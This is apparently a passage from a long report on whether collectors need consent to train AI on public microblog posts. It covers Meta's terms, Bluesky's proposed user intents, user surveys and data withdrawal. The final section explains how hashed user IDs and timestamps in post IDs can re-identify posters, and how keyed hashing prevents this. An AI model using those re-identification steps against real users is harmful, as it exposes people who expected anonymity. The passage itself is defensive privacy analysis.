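Manic (2026) points out in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* that Meta's rewording removed "train" but kept "develop". A publisher accepting the new version could not tell whether developing an advertising product included training a model for it. Legal experts also told Nieman Lab that the new version might override robots.txt files (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*). If so, a publisher that had used robots.txt to block Meta's crawler could have authorised it merely by keeping a business account.

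The choice was also not very free. *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (Free Speech Center, 2026) reports critics' complaints that the terms would bind every business client, even those that objected, without payment. On 30 October, the UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), opened an investigation into whether Meta is abusing a dominant position. The CMA is concerned that thousands of British businesses rely on Meta to reach customers and would have no choice about whether or how Meta uses their content. The investigation also covers the current terms, and evidence gathering runs to January 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*).

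Another problem with the clause was that it covered pages "made available through" anyone's use of Meta's products. Read literally, that includes a page that an account holder links to on Facebook but does not own, and the account holder cannot consent on the owner's behalf. Someone who signs up to a microblog can only click to accept the terms, without the support the businesses had from lawyers, trade associations and politicians.

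### Silence from the site and from the poster

Only Bluesky can edit its robots.txt file, so a collector cannot infer what the baker wants from the absence of a rule against AI crawlers in 2024. Although such a rule is decent evidence that a site refuses crawling, its absence is very weak evidence that anyone agrees to it.

Even when website owners welcomed crawlers, they may not have been agreeing to AI training. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that they let search engines' crawlers in because they wanted readers to find their sites, and calls the later use of those crawlers for generative AI "a bait and switch". A draft standard by Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, would let a site's operator set preferences by purpose in robots.txt, such as "no AI training". But the operator would still decide for everyone who posts on the site,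 and a collector who takes posts from the firehose doesn't need to load the site's web pages.

An opt-out form lets posters decide only if they know about it. Meta used an opt-out approach for Muse Image, an image generator it launched on 7 July 2026. One feature let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and include that person's likeness in a new picture. Meta did not notify people when others used their likenesses, and anyone who objected had to opt out, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The feature used photos as references for new images, which is different from training on them, but Meta still treated silence as consent.

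The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out, and the talent agency CAA demanded "clear, documented consent". Meta removed the feature on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), the company said it had meant to let people control whether others could reference their public content.

Meta's statement has some basis, because a control did exist. But few of the people affected can have heard of the feature within three days, let alone found the setting, so their failure to opt out is very weak evidence of consent. Some of those who did opt out may not have stayed opted out. Kanchwala (2026), in *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta’s AI Image Tool*, records complaints from users that the switch turned itself back on.

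A better opt-out would show every user a prompt before training on their posts began, let them refuse with one tap and give them several weeks to respond. Not responding would then be stronger evidence of consent than failing to change a setting buried in a menu, though some people would still ignore the prompt without reading it. Platforms seldom offer this kind of opt-out. Surfshark, which sells privacy software and so has an interest in the result, found that eight of the ten most popular social-media platforms turn AI training on by default. Davison (2026) reports in *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training* that Reddit offers no way to opt out.

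### Bluesky's user intents

In early 2025 Bluesky proposed "user intents", machine-readable settings that would let people state in advance whether they allow four uses of their public data: generative AI, bridging to other networks, bulk datasets and public archiving. The settings would apply to a whole account, in every app built on Bluesky's underlying protocol. Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, defended the plan by saying that AI companies were already scraping Bluesky, where everything is "public like a website is public", as Slashdot quotes her. Under the proposal, companies that build training sets "are expected to respect this intent when they see it". Bluesky acknowledges in the proposal that the signal "is not legally enforceable", according to Business Ghana, and claims only "ethical weight" for it.

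Someone who sets generative AI to "allow" has actively agreed to a recognisable use of their data and can change the setting later. This is closer to consent than any of the cases above in which users said nothing. But every account would start as "undefined", and Fediverse Report explains that projects would decide for themselves whether to use data from such accounts. "Undefined" is accurate for someone who hasn't stated a preference, but it leaves the decision to the projects, which have the strongest interest in treating it as permission.

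The categories are also broad. ngerakines, a developer who wants finer choices, gives the example of someone who doesn't mind a model looking up their post to answer a question but objects to a model being trained on it. ngerakines also favours a time stamp on each preference, which would let a collector show what the poster had chosen on the day of collection.

The four categories don't ensure that users' preferences reach developers who download a released dataset. Suppose the baker allows bulk datasets but disallows generative AI. A releaser may then include the baker's posts, but a developer who downloads the file needs some way to learn that the baker disallows generative AI. If the file contains user IDs, the developer can look up the current setting. If it contains only code numbers to hide people's identities, as Failla and Rossetti's does, the developer can't find out what each person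 allows unless the releaser stores each account's preferences with its posts and keeps them up to date.

Bluesky had not added user intents to its app by autumn 2026. Its *Visibility preferences* documentation lists two settings, one that hides posts from algorithmic recommendations and one that hides them from people who are not logged in. Neither setting covers training or makes a post private, since all posts remain "technically accessible to anyone". *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo*, by bnewbold.net, demonstrates the proposal with a settings page and a modified copy of the app, and ngerakines was still discussing it as a proposal in 2026.

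The setting for recommendations, which arrived that September, is a single true-or-false value that any app can read. Ray (2026), in *Using the Content Visibility Declaration*, tells developers to treat a missing record as "false", meaning that the person has not asked to be hidden. Here Bluesky did specify that silence counts as permission. This default is easy to defend for recommendations, because people post partly so that others will come across what they write, but the same default for training would need a different argument. The setting also shows that publishing a preference is technically simple, so the delay with user intents probably has other causes.

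### Asking people and asking communities

A direct request can meet all five conditions, as the message to the baker did. But asking people directly is slow, many will take the request for spam, and some account owners have died. A request can also mislead, for instance by mentioning "research" when the dataset will be open to any company.

Some online groups might prefer to decide together. Each Mastodon server, for example, can set rules for its members. Suppose 300 members of one server vote to let a researcher publish their posts and 200 vote against. The 200 have not consented, and the majority has no right to consent for them. The members also can't consent for people on other servers who replied to them.

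Unlike a vote to allow collection, a vote to refuse can reasonably be applied to the whole server, because members who would have agreed can still offer the researcher their own posts. A community's decision therefore works best as a first step, after which the researcher asks individuals. Even without a vote, a community's norms can suggest how its members would respond. According to *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, consent and authors' rights are central norms on open social networks, whereas AI developers commonly take whatever they can read. A collector who knows this can't assume that users will welcome collection.

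### What survives in a reply thread

Training on conversations makes consent much harder to obtain, because an exchange needs a yes from everyone in it. Assume that 40% of posters answer a request, and that 53.4% of those agree, a share taken from a survey that the next section describes. If people decide independently, the proportion of exchanges among $k$ people that a developer may use is

$$s_k = (0.40 \times 0.534)^k = 0.2136^k$$

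A developer who treats silence as a yes would remove only people who answered and refused, who make up $0.40 \times 0.466$, or about 19%. The same answers from the same people then give very different datasets:

| People in the exchange | Usable if silence means no | Usable if silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 81% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 66% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 54% |

The second rule keeps more than fourteen times as many two-person exchanges as the first. Most of that difference comes from people who never answered, so the dispute over opt-in and opt-out is largely about how to treat them.

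About 4 million pairs would remain if 4.6% of the 87.7 million replies in Failla and Rossetti's dataset were usable. The true number would be somewhat higher, because some people reply to themselves to continue a thread, and then only one person has to consent. People who talk to each other may also make similar decisions about consent. If the correlation between two people's decisions is $\rho$, the usable share of pairs is $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$, with $p = 0.2136$. A modest correlation of 0.2 would raise the share from 4.6% to 7.9%.

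The remaining posts would not be a fair sample. Suppose that half of the posters like AI and half dislike it, and that among those who answer, 80% of the first group and 26.8% of the second agree. The average is still 53.4%. If both groups respond at the same rate, a single post by an enthusiast is three times as likely to be kept as one by a sceptic. For exchanges between two people from the same group the ratio is nine to one, and for three people it is about 27 to one. Almost all long discussions among sceptics would be lost, along with most threads with many participants, whatever their views on AI, and almost everything involving abandoned accounts.

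### The case for requiring consent

*Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that people should be able to say whether their writing may train a model, and to sell a licence for it if it is valuable. It wants legislation to make such choices binding. The underlying argument has three steps:

1. Releasing posts or training on them makes people's words serve someone else's purpose, often a commercial one.
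2. Using people's words for a purpose they may not share requires their agreement, unless there is a strong reason to go ahead without it.
3. Posting in public does not by itself express that agreement.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, and that step needs its exception. Critics and satirists use people's words for purposes those people dislike, and it would be unreasonable to make them ask first. The step is most convincing when applied to an illustrator whose work helps to build a competing product, or to someone whose user ID appears beside an old post about depression. It is least convincing when applied to a baker's bread tip among billions of other sentences, because the baker loses nothing measurable if a chatbot learns from it.

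Supporters of consent can reply that this reasoning would defeat everyone's claim, because each post is negligible by itself, even though the posts together are very valuable to developers. This is a good argument for giving posters some say, or some share, as a group. It is less clear that it gives each person a veto, since one person's refusal barely changes the product.

Opponents say that asking is impossible at this scale. Failla and Rossetti would have had to message 4.1 million accounts, which would have been one of the largest spam campaigns in Bluesky's history. The objection is correct about individual requests for a general-purpose model trained on trillions of words, but it is much weaker for a small project. At the rates above, a developer who needs 10,000 two-person exchanges has to start with about 219,000, which is laborious but possible. If people stored a preference with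 their accounts, software could check all 4.1 million settings without messaging anyone. Being unable to ask people does not mean that they have agreed, so the collector needs another justification, such as the value of the research, and should state it.

Using only posts whose authors consent skews the data, a problem that supporters of consent tend to overlook. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that plenty of content is available and that many authors do agree, which addresses how much data there is but not who is missing from it. A study of hostility towards AI that included only people who agreed to AI research would be nearly worthless. Chatbot developers can correct the skew more easily because they already select and rewrite their material. They can pay people from underrepresented groups to contribute, or keep a consenting person's reply and write a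 new question for it, so that they don't also need the original questioner's consent. If they do neither, the chatbot may understand some people's ways of speaking worse than others', including those of people who refused.

The remaining objection is that a consent rule helps the largest platforms. X can point to terms that its users accepted, while an outside researcher has to ask people one by one. A rule that worked this way would give conversational data to a few companies without protecting the public any better. The rule should therefore hold platforms to the same five conditions, which acceptance of their terms does not meet. Platforms would still keep some advantage, because they can ask every user at the next login and outsiders have no comparable way to reach them. Regulators could require platforms to share the answers in a form that others can use, as user intents would have done.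 Without some such measure, the objection remains serious.

### Withdrawing consent

Suppose that a year later the baker deletes the reply about overproofing. People delete posts for many reasons, including typos, and a collector cannot know which one applied. A collector loses little by treating every deletion as a withdrawal of consent, except in archives that keep what politicians say in office.

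When a user deletes a post, Bluesky stops showing it and sends out a deletion notice, but someone who recorded the firehose for one week in 2024 and then disconnected never receives that notice. Bluesky's setting that hides posts from logged-out readers works on old posts as well as new ones, because the service checks it each time it serves a post. Twitter's old rule that researchers could share only post IDs had a similar effect, since anyone using the IDs had to retrieve the text from Twitter. A file that contains the text can be read without any such check.

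Even if whoever released such a file publishes a new version without the baker's posts, older copies remain. An archive that approves each applicant, like Indiana University's, can at least ask those it approved to delete their copies, whereas someone who lets anyone download the files usually doesn't know who has them.

Some of what the baker wrote will also remain in other people's posts. If the person with the collapsed loaf replied "Thanks, and good luck with the night shifts", that post still reveals a detail the baker may have wanted to remove. Its parent field also contains the baker's user ID. The person who replied has not withdrawn anything, so a careful publisher would remove only the ID and the mention of night shifts.

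A trained model is harder to change. Training spreads the influence of each text across a huge set of numbers, so no row in the model corresponds to the baker's reply. Retraining the model without the reply is reliable but far too expensive to justify for one post. Machine unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed every trace. A filter can stop the chatbot from repeating a memorised passage but does not change the model. Most developers who respond at all will leave the post out of the next model. Luís Costa of Surfshark, whom Davison quotes, says that opting out "cannot undo the training that has already occurred". Opting out also did not remove images that others had already generated with Muse Image, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), a machine-written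 entry in a database of AI incidents.

People can therefore withdraw consent to training only until a certain date, and their consent isn't informed unless they know that date. The researcher's message gave the baker a deadline of 1 June. A developer should also give a deadline, and should record which posts went into which model so that a later withdrawal still applies to the next model.

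## What users know and expect

Collectors who never asked for consent can argue that people who post in public expect strangers to copy what they write. Critics reply that people who answer a question about bread don't expect their answers to train a chatbot. Researchers have tested such claims in surveys and interviews, and some of the results seem to conflict. In one survey, most Twitter users thought researchers should need permission to use tweets, but most would also have given it. Much of the apparent conflict arises because "expect" can mean three different things.

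### Three meanings of "expect"

A user's expectation can be a prediction about what will happen to a post. For example, a baker who posts a reply blaming a collapsed loaf on overproofing may predict that a few strangers will read it and that nobody will save it.

An expectation can also be a view about what others are allowed to do. A parent who says "I expect you home by ten" may be fairly sure that the child will be late. Similarly, the baker may think that researchers have to ask before they publish a post, whether or not they usually ask. Such a view can be about what the rules are or what they should be, and surveys often don't distinguish between the two.

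Finally, people say which uses of their own posts they would accept. Someone might let a university study a reply they wrote but refuse to let a company train a chatbot on it.

A person can expect companies to take their posts, think it wrong, and still agree when a researcher asks to use them. So when a data collector or a critic cites a survey, it supports only claims about what the survey measured, whether that was expectation, approval or willingness to consent.

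### Twitter users and academic research

The most detailed survey dates from July 2016. Two researchers recruited Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and reported the answers of 268 people who mainly used a public account. Of these, 93% lived in the United States, and the average age was 32. All the questions about the use of tweets concerned academic research, not AI training.

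Most respondents (61.2%) hadn't known that researchers sometimes use tweets. Many (42.7%) wrongly believed that researchers may not use a tweet without the user's permission. Of those who believed this, most thought that research ethics forbade it, and about a quarter thought that Twitter's terms did, although Twitter's policies allowed it. Most respondents (64.9%) said that researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission.

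If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53.4% of respondents would agree, 13.8% would refuse, and 32.8% said it would depend. Using the 53.4% to predict how many people will consent counts those who said it would depend as refusals, although a good explanation might persuade some of them.

At least 18% of respondents must have wanted researchers to need permission even though they were willing to give it, since 64.9% and 53.4% add up to 118.3%. One respondent wouldn't have minded at all if told beforehand and given a chance to read the findings.

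Comfort also depended heavily on the details. The table adds together "somewhat" and "very", and leaves out neutral answers:

| How researchers use the tweets | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| One of your tweets | 27% | 49% |
| Your entire Twitter history | 49% | 33% |
| Your tweet among millions | 21% | 53% |
| Your tweet among a few dozen | 47% | 29% |
| Only a computer program analyses it | 17% | 53% |
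| Researchers read it | 37% | 38% |
| They also analyse your public profile | 55% | 24% |
| They quote it without your name | 26% | 48% |
| They quote it with your username | 56% | 22% |
| You had deleted it | 64% | 16% |
| They never tell you | 67% | 17% |

The survey gives more support to analysing posts in bulk than to publishing them. People were most comfortable when their tweet was one of millions and only a program analysed it, which is a fair description of training. But a released dataset also has many of the features that made people uncomfortable. Van Strien released a million Bluesky posts with user IDs and without notifying the users. Failla and Rossetti's dataset hid the names but contained entire post histories, and any fixed file keeps posts that people later delete.

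People who do paid tasks online may be more at ease with research than other Twitter users, because many of those tasks are research. But respondents read in the survey's introduction that researchers usually don't inform the people whose tweets they use, which may have made some warier. The figures also exclude another 100 respondents, who mainly used protected (locked) accounts and were less favourable throughout.

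### Who wants the posts

The American survey asked only about academics. In Britain, Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2017) also asked about government and companies in *Users' View of Ethics in Social Media Research*. They distributed an online survey through social networks and received 564 responses, though fewer people answered the individual questions. 16% were quite or very concerned about universities using their Twitter posts for research, compared with 49% for government and 51% for companies.

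Users' approval of academic research is therefore poor evidence that they would approve of a commercial developer using their posts. Profit can't fully explain the difference, since people worried almost as much about government. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had about twice the odds of greater concern about both government and companies, but did not differ clearly from others about universities. People with more to fear from exposure may care more about who sees their posts. The sample was not random and had an average age of 25, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to British Twitter users.

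Just under 80% of respondents agreed that they would expect academics to ask for consent before publishing their posts, and 90% wanted to stay anonymous. The consent figure is hard to interpret because some respondents may have taken "expect" to mean that academics would ask, and others that they should.

Williams and colleagues also found that people who knew what Twitter's terms allowed were less likely to expect to be asked. About three-quarters of respondents knew that they had consented, by accepting the terms, to third parties getting some of their information. Their odds of expecting to be asked were 0.62 times those of the other respondents. Perhaps they predicted no request because they knew nobody was obliged to make one, or perhaps they thought that accepting the terms was consent enough. However, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 0.37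 to 1.04, so there may be no difference between the groups.

The same chapter reports earlier focus groups and interviews with 34 people. Participants fell roughly into those who accepted research on social media, those who distrusted it and those who felt nobody would listen to them anyway. Some of those who accepted it said they posted only what they were happy for anyone to see. Others thought the writer's intended use of a post was what mattered, however open the site.

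### Asking about AI training

Surveys that ask directly about training find much more opposition, though how much depends on the sample and the wording. For the largest, YouGov polled 12,876 American adults, weighted to match the population, on 2 and 3 May 2024. It asked whether AI companies should be allowed to train on the open internet, "which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". Of those polled, 44% said no and 20% said yes, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. The remaining 36% took neither side.

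Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, report far stronger opposition. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent", and gave social media posts as their first example. Among 212 members of the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour. Among 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI, 64% were against and 31% in favour.

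Loakman and Lin describe this as a result about the consent of copyright holders, but the question did not mention copyright. The result is therefore more relevant to ordinary posters, who may care about privacy or being asked rather than ownership. However, the question grouped posts with PDFs and YouTube videos, so some respondents may have been thinking of professional creators.

The 90% figure is probably higher than the true level of opposition among the public. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people exchange survey answers, and most respondents lived in Europe. Only 10% of their public sample expected AI to have a good long-term effect on society, compared with 17% in a much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center. Their question also specified training "without consent", which is easier to oppose than training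 in general, the subject of YouGov's question. The gap between the public and practitioners is more informative, because both groups answered the same question. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners see asking for permission as slow and expensive, and may gain from not having to do it.

A third survey asked Meta users in Germany about AI training that was already under way. According to Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Meta began training AI on the public data of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe on 27 May 2025, unless they objected. The privacy campaign group noyb, which was threatening to sue Meta over the training, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 users. noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that 27% had never heard of the plans and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for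 AI training. About 40% of users on each service remembered Meta's notification, but only 21% of people aged 16 to 30 did.

The 7% is striking, but it leaves out people who don't care either way, who would accept the training without wanting it. noyb also describes the result as being about personal data and doesn't mention that the training covered public material, so it is unclear whether respondents had their private messages in mind. The notification figures are harder to dismiss, because they show how few people a large company reached with a message about their own data.

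Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, studied the sharing of ChatGPT conversations rather than social-media posts. Each of 300 American ChatGPT users rated how appropriate it was for someone to receive their conversations in 30 short scenarios. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including the recipient and the purpose, which was sometimes training future AI models and sometimes creating a public dataset for AI research. Asking for consent, making the conversations anonymous and removing personal details all affected the ratings, but the recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect.

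That seems to contradict the British survey, in which people trusted universities more than companies. The kind of data may explain the difference. Participants in the study by Tran and colleagues rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than social media posts, and 82% considered the conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. People may object to anyone having their chats, but whether they object to the use of their posts may depend on who is using them. Anonymity mattered to them in both cases.

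None of these surveys asked microblog users about releasing their reply threads as training data for chatbots. The general direction of opinion is fairly clear, since only a small minority of the public was supportive in all three surveys about training. But someone who opposes training without consent might still agree if asked, as many Twitter users would have done in 2016. Neither YouGov nor Loakman and Lin asked about that.

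### Finding out afterwards

People's own accounts help explain the opposition. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to identify 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and sort them by theme. One theme was training on people's data without their consent. Many of these writers had learned of the practice only afterwards, too late to decide on it, and described "horror" and invasions of privacy. Others had tried to opt out but found the process obscure, or found that an update had reset their choice. Because the researchers were looking for complaints, the posts can't show how common such feelings are.

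The interview study *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses the term "reluctant data contributors" for people who would withdraw their data from training if they had the information and the choice. One interviewee, Maddie, had realised that all her public writing, including her research blogs, was now training data. Another, Sabrina, knew about the practice and kept working with online data, but did not want anyone to take that as consent.

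### Bluesky and Mastodon users

*Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about today's open microblogs. It reports interviews held between June and August 2026 with 20 people who had used Bluesky or Mastodon for at least a year, 12 of whom had technical experience with the platforms. The participants discussed seven possible uses of generative AI on these networks, such as correcting a post's grammar, illustrating it or summarising a feed. None of the seven involved training on posts, so participants who objected to such training raised the subject themselves.

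In the study, which identifies participants only by number, P7 listed labour and copyright among the problems with generative AI. P12 avoided AI-generated images partly because developers had trained the models on artists' work. P17 considered the social costs of AI "pretty indisputable", but said that a fair way of obtaining consent and paying for training data could change some of their opinions. Developers could in principle meet that condition.

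P19 proposed that people signal whether they are comfortable with AI systems ingesting their posts, and have ways to interact with others with compatible preferences. This goes further than Bluesky's proposed user intents, which don't affect whom a person talks to. It could also produce more reply threads in which everyone has agreed to that use of their posts.

Some participants changed their minds as they talked. P1 started with "AI bad!" but came to find some uses helpful, and P10 turned out to be less opposed to AI than expected. The softened take in the study's title was P12's and concerned summaries of trending topics. These shifts suggest that an answer to a single survey question about AI may not be a settled view. They don't show growing acceptance of training, which the interviewers didn't ask about. Because only 20 volunteers took part, the interviews can show what reasons people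 have but not how common those reasons are.

### The backlash against Attie

In March 2026, Bluesky introduced Attie, an AI tool that lets people create custom feeds without writing code. Within days, Attie's account was the second most blocked on the network, after US Vice President J. D. Vance's. The Lowdown Blog's *Bluesky's New AI Tool Is Already Its 2nd Most Blocked Account* (2026) gives about 125,000 blocks and 1,500 followers as of 30 March. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* gives 142,695 blocks and 2,259 followers a day later.

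These numbers are large for a block list, but only about 0.3% of Bluesky's roughly 43 million users had blocked Attie. Many of the rest were probably inactive or had never heard of it, so the fact that they didn't block it is weak evidence of their views, just as failing to use an opt-out form is.

A block also doesn't record a reason. One angry post, reproduced in CCStartup (2026), objected to training data, calling all such technology "built on theft". It also complained about the resources AI uses, asked for an edit button and wanted people to find things on Bluesky without a machine's help. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that some people may also have disliked relying on Anthropic, whose model Attie uses, others may have worried about how the tool uses data from across the network, and others may have seen no need for it when custom feeds already existed.

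Attie is therefore weak evidence about training on posts. Bluesky had presented it as a way to give people more control over their feeds, and said after the backlash that the goal was not to generate content. The company also promised to look into ways to take account of the preferences of people who had blocked Attie. Blocking is a deliberate act, unlike silence, but it would be a stretch to treat it as a view on training, which nobody had asked users about.

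### Should a mistaken expectation bind anyone?

A user's false belief about what will happen to their posts does not by itself give anyone a duty to honor it. Suppose the baker assumes that Bluesky deletes every post after a month, though Bluesky has never said so. It would be unreasonable to hold every collector to that assumption, and impossible to respect the different assumptions of 43 million people.

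Most respondents in 2016 didn't know that academic researchers used posts. If most posters were likewise unaware that conversation datasets existed, a collector can't argue that they knowingly accepted the risk of ending up in one, and has to justify the use in some other way.

Someone who read in 2024 that Bluesky would not train generative AI on its users' posts might well have concluded that nobody would. The promise covered only Bluesky, but the mistake was easy to make, and the platform could have prevented it with one more sentence at sign-up. A collector who knows that people make this mistake and relies on it to get franker posts is taking advantage of them.

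The 64.9% who wanted researchers to need permission were expressing an opinion about what should be allowed, which Twitter's terms can't refute. They could still be wrong. Respondents to a short survey don't have to weigh the drawbacks of a consent rule, such as research samples that exclude people who refuse. A majority might also want reporters to ask before quoting them, but that would be a poor reason to require it. Given the surveys, collectors need to justify going ahead against most people's wishes, but majority opinion doesn't decide every case.

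### When an announcement changes what people expect

Suppose a platform announces that it will sell every post to AI developers from next month, and soon every user predicts the sale. If a practice is acceptable whenever people predict it, the platform has made the sale acceptable just by announcing it. This is the circularity problem. Users' expectations were supposed to limit what the platform does, but the platform can create those expectations itself. The largest companies could do this most easily, since they can notify all their users and their plans make the news.

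noyb comes close to this trap when it argues that the 27% who had not heard of Meta's plans had no reasonable expectation of them. By that logic, the 73% who had heard did have one, and Meta could deal with the rest by sending a more prominent e-mail. The finding that only 7% wanted the training is a better basis for noyb's case, because most people had heard of the plans and very few had come to want them. A British survey from 2015, which Williams and colleagues cite, points the same way. In it, 60% of respondents knew that platforms could share their data with third parties, and the same proportion thought that they should not do so for research.

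Announcements thus seem to change what people predict much more than what they accept, which is a good reason to give acceptance more weight. But what people accept can also change under pressure. Some of the British focus-group participants had stopped objecting because they thought objecting was useless. If platforms train on posts by default for ten years, low opposition in a later survey may reflect resignation rather than agreement. Surveys taken before a practice became normal, or of people who can still refuse it, are more trustworthy.

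An announcement also can't change what people expected when they wrote their older posts. Norway's consumer council argued in a May 2025 letter that people who had shared their data with Meta earlier could not have reasonably expected AI training (Forbrukerrådet, 2025). *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) makes a similar point with a scenario in which an assembly of users and non-users refuses to allow the use of old images, partly because the people who uploaded them could not have known that generative AI was coming. In the scenario, a company that wants newer images has to ask again.

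People can't have consented to a use of their posts that they could not have foreseen, but that doesn't make every such use wrong. Someone who posted in 2010 could not have foreseen a tool that reads posts aloud to blind people in a natural voice, but probably would not object to it. A developer who wants to use old posts therefore has to ask the writers for consent now or give reasons that don't depend on what the writers expected.

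For new posts, an announcement can make a difference if people are free to act on it. If a new Mastodon server stated on its sign-up page that it would publish all members' posts for AI training, people who joined could easily have chosen another server and would have little reason to complain later that they expected something else. X's users could not switch as easily when its new terms on AI training took effect in November 2024. They could then predict how their posts would be used, but the fact that they stayed is weak evidence that they accepted it.

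## How user IDs and timestamps identify people

In the British survey, 90% of respondents wanted to stay anonymous if academics published their posts. People who release datasets usually try to keep users anonymous by deleting names, but user IDs, post IDs and exact times can identify an account just as reliably. It is then often easy to identify the person, because many people post under their own name or mention where they work.

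### Four identifiers in one reply

The baker's reply about overproofing appears under a handle, the visible name of the account. Anyone can search for a handle while it is in use, though users can change their handles and an old one may lead nowhere. On Bluesky, a handle can also be a web domain that the account holder controls, which may reveal their employer. People also mention each other's handles in their posts, so deleting the author column from a dataset leaves many handles in the text. *BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of Bluesky posts for training models to imitate groups of users, replaced every handle inside a post with a placeholder, including custom handles such as that of the governor of Wisconsin.

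A user ID identifies an account better than the handle does, even though it looks like a random string and so seems harmless. The ID stays the same when the handle changes, and software can use it to look up the current handle.

The post ID is the address of a single post. On Bluesky it contains the user ID. On X it is only a number, but according to X's documentation, a program can use it to retrieve the post, and the post shows who wrote it.

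The parent-post ID can expose two people. It leads to the post by the person whose loaf collapsed, and anyone who opens that post can see the replies, including the baker's. If the baker's is the only reply, a reader can identify the baker even after the baker's own IDs have been removed.

### Why hashing a user ID fails

Some dataset publishers replace each user ID with a hash, a code computed from the ID by a mathematical function. The same ID always produces the same hash, and the hash by itself does not reveal the ID. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warned companies in July 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous.

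An attacker can find the account behind a hashed ID by hashing every ID on a list of all accounts with the same function and seeing which result matches the code in the dataset. An ordinary laptop can hash the IDs of Bluesky's roughly 43 million users in about a minute. The FTC cites its former chief technologist Ed Felten, who wrote in 2012 that guessing and checking could reverse the hash of a US Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. Social Security numbers have nine digits, so there are a billion possible numbers to check, more than twenty times the number of Bluesky accounts.

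Companies have relied on hashing in much more sensitive cases. According to an FTC complaint, the online counselling service BetterHelp sent Facebook the hashed e-mail addresses of its visitors and users, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned from this who was seeking mental health help.

The releaser can prevent the attack by combining each user ID with a secret key, a long random number, before hashing it. An attacker can still list every account but cannot compute the codes without the key. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used a 32-byte key, which has $2^{256}$ possible values, far too many to try.

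Random numbers not calculated from the user IDs work equally well, provided they really are random. In 2018 the Australian state of Victoria gave the entrants in a data-science competition three years of public-transport records, with each travel card's number replaced by a new one. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, found that the new numbers partly followed the age of the cards. The last 180,000 numbers all belonged to cards whose first recorded trip came after 1 May 2018. *FUBU-EPSTEIN* (2026), which describes a dataset of tweets about the Jeffrey Epstein case, avoids this mistake by shuffling the numbers for posts and users at random.

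Even with a good key, the data is only pseudonymised, since whoever holds the key can recompute every code. But keeping the key helps people who want to leave the BluePrint dataset. They enter their user ID in a form, and the maintainers can then recompute their codes and delete the matching posts. The form also spares them from posting their user ID on a public page, as papposilenus had to. If the maintainers destroyed the key, nobody could reverse the codes, but the maintainers would have no easy way to find a person's posts.

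### The time inside an ID

After a releaser deletes the time column from a dataset, the IDs may still contain the time. X builds both post IDs and user IDs from the time of creation, the number of the server that issued them, and a counter for IDs issued within the same millisecond.

Bluesky's post addresses work similarly. The last part of the address is the post's record key, which software usually generates from its clock when it creates the record, according to *Record Keys*, part of the AT Protocol specification on which Bluesky runs. AT Protocol's *Timestamp Identifiers (TIDs)* says the 13-character key encodes the number of microseconds since the start of 1970, so anyone can convert it back to a date and time. The specification's example, 3jzfcijpj2z2a, converts to just after 15:03:01 UTC on 30 June 2023.

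Bluesky's *Timestamps* advises developers not to read record keys as times, because an app can put any value there and nothing in the network checks it. This is good advice for anyone who needs every time to be correct, but an attacker needs only enough correct times to find a match, and most apps have no reason to falsify them.

If a releaser removes the user ID from each Bluesky address but keeps the last 13 characters as a label for the post, the dataset still contains the time of the post to a fraction of a second. An attacker who has recorded the firehose doesn't need to decode the label, because searching for it in their own copy will usually bring up the post and its author.

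Parent-post IDs also help reveal when a reply was posted. The baker's reply must have come after the post it answers and before any answer to it. If the releaser removes the reply's own ID but leaves the IDs of those other posts, an attacker can often narrow the reply's time to within a few minutes.

### How many times it takes to find an account

Suppose a dataset's publisher replaces each person's ID with a random code and has a program rephrase the posts so that nobody can search for the wording, but keeps the timestamps. An attacker who wants to know who is behind one code can search an archive of the platform for accounts that posted at all the same times.

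The right account will be among the results. Whether the attacker can recognise it depends on how many wrong accounts happen to match too. The expected number is

$$E = N q^k, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts, $k$ is the number of separate intervals the attacker checks, and $q$ is the chance that an unrelated account posted in any one of them. This chance depends on the average rate $r$ at which an account posts and the length $t$ of the interval.

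A platform with 10 million accounts and 50 posts a second would get 4.3 million posts a day, somewhat fewer than the 6.2 million logged in the Bluesky study. The average account would post about once every 2.3 days, so $r$ is 0.000005 posts a second.

| Times recorded to the | Chance $q$ | Wrong accounts after one match | After two | After four | Matches that leave fewer than one |
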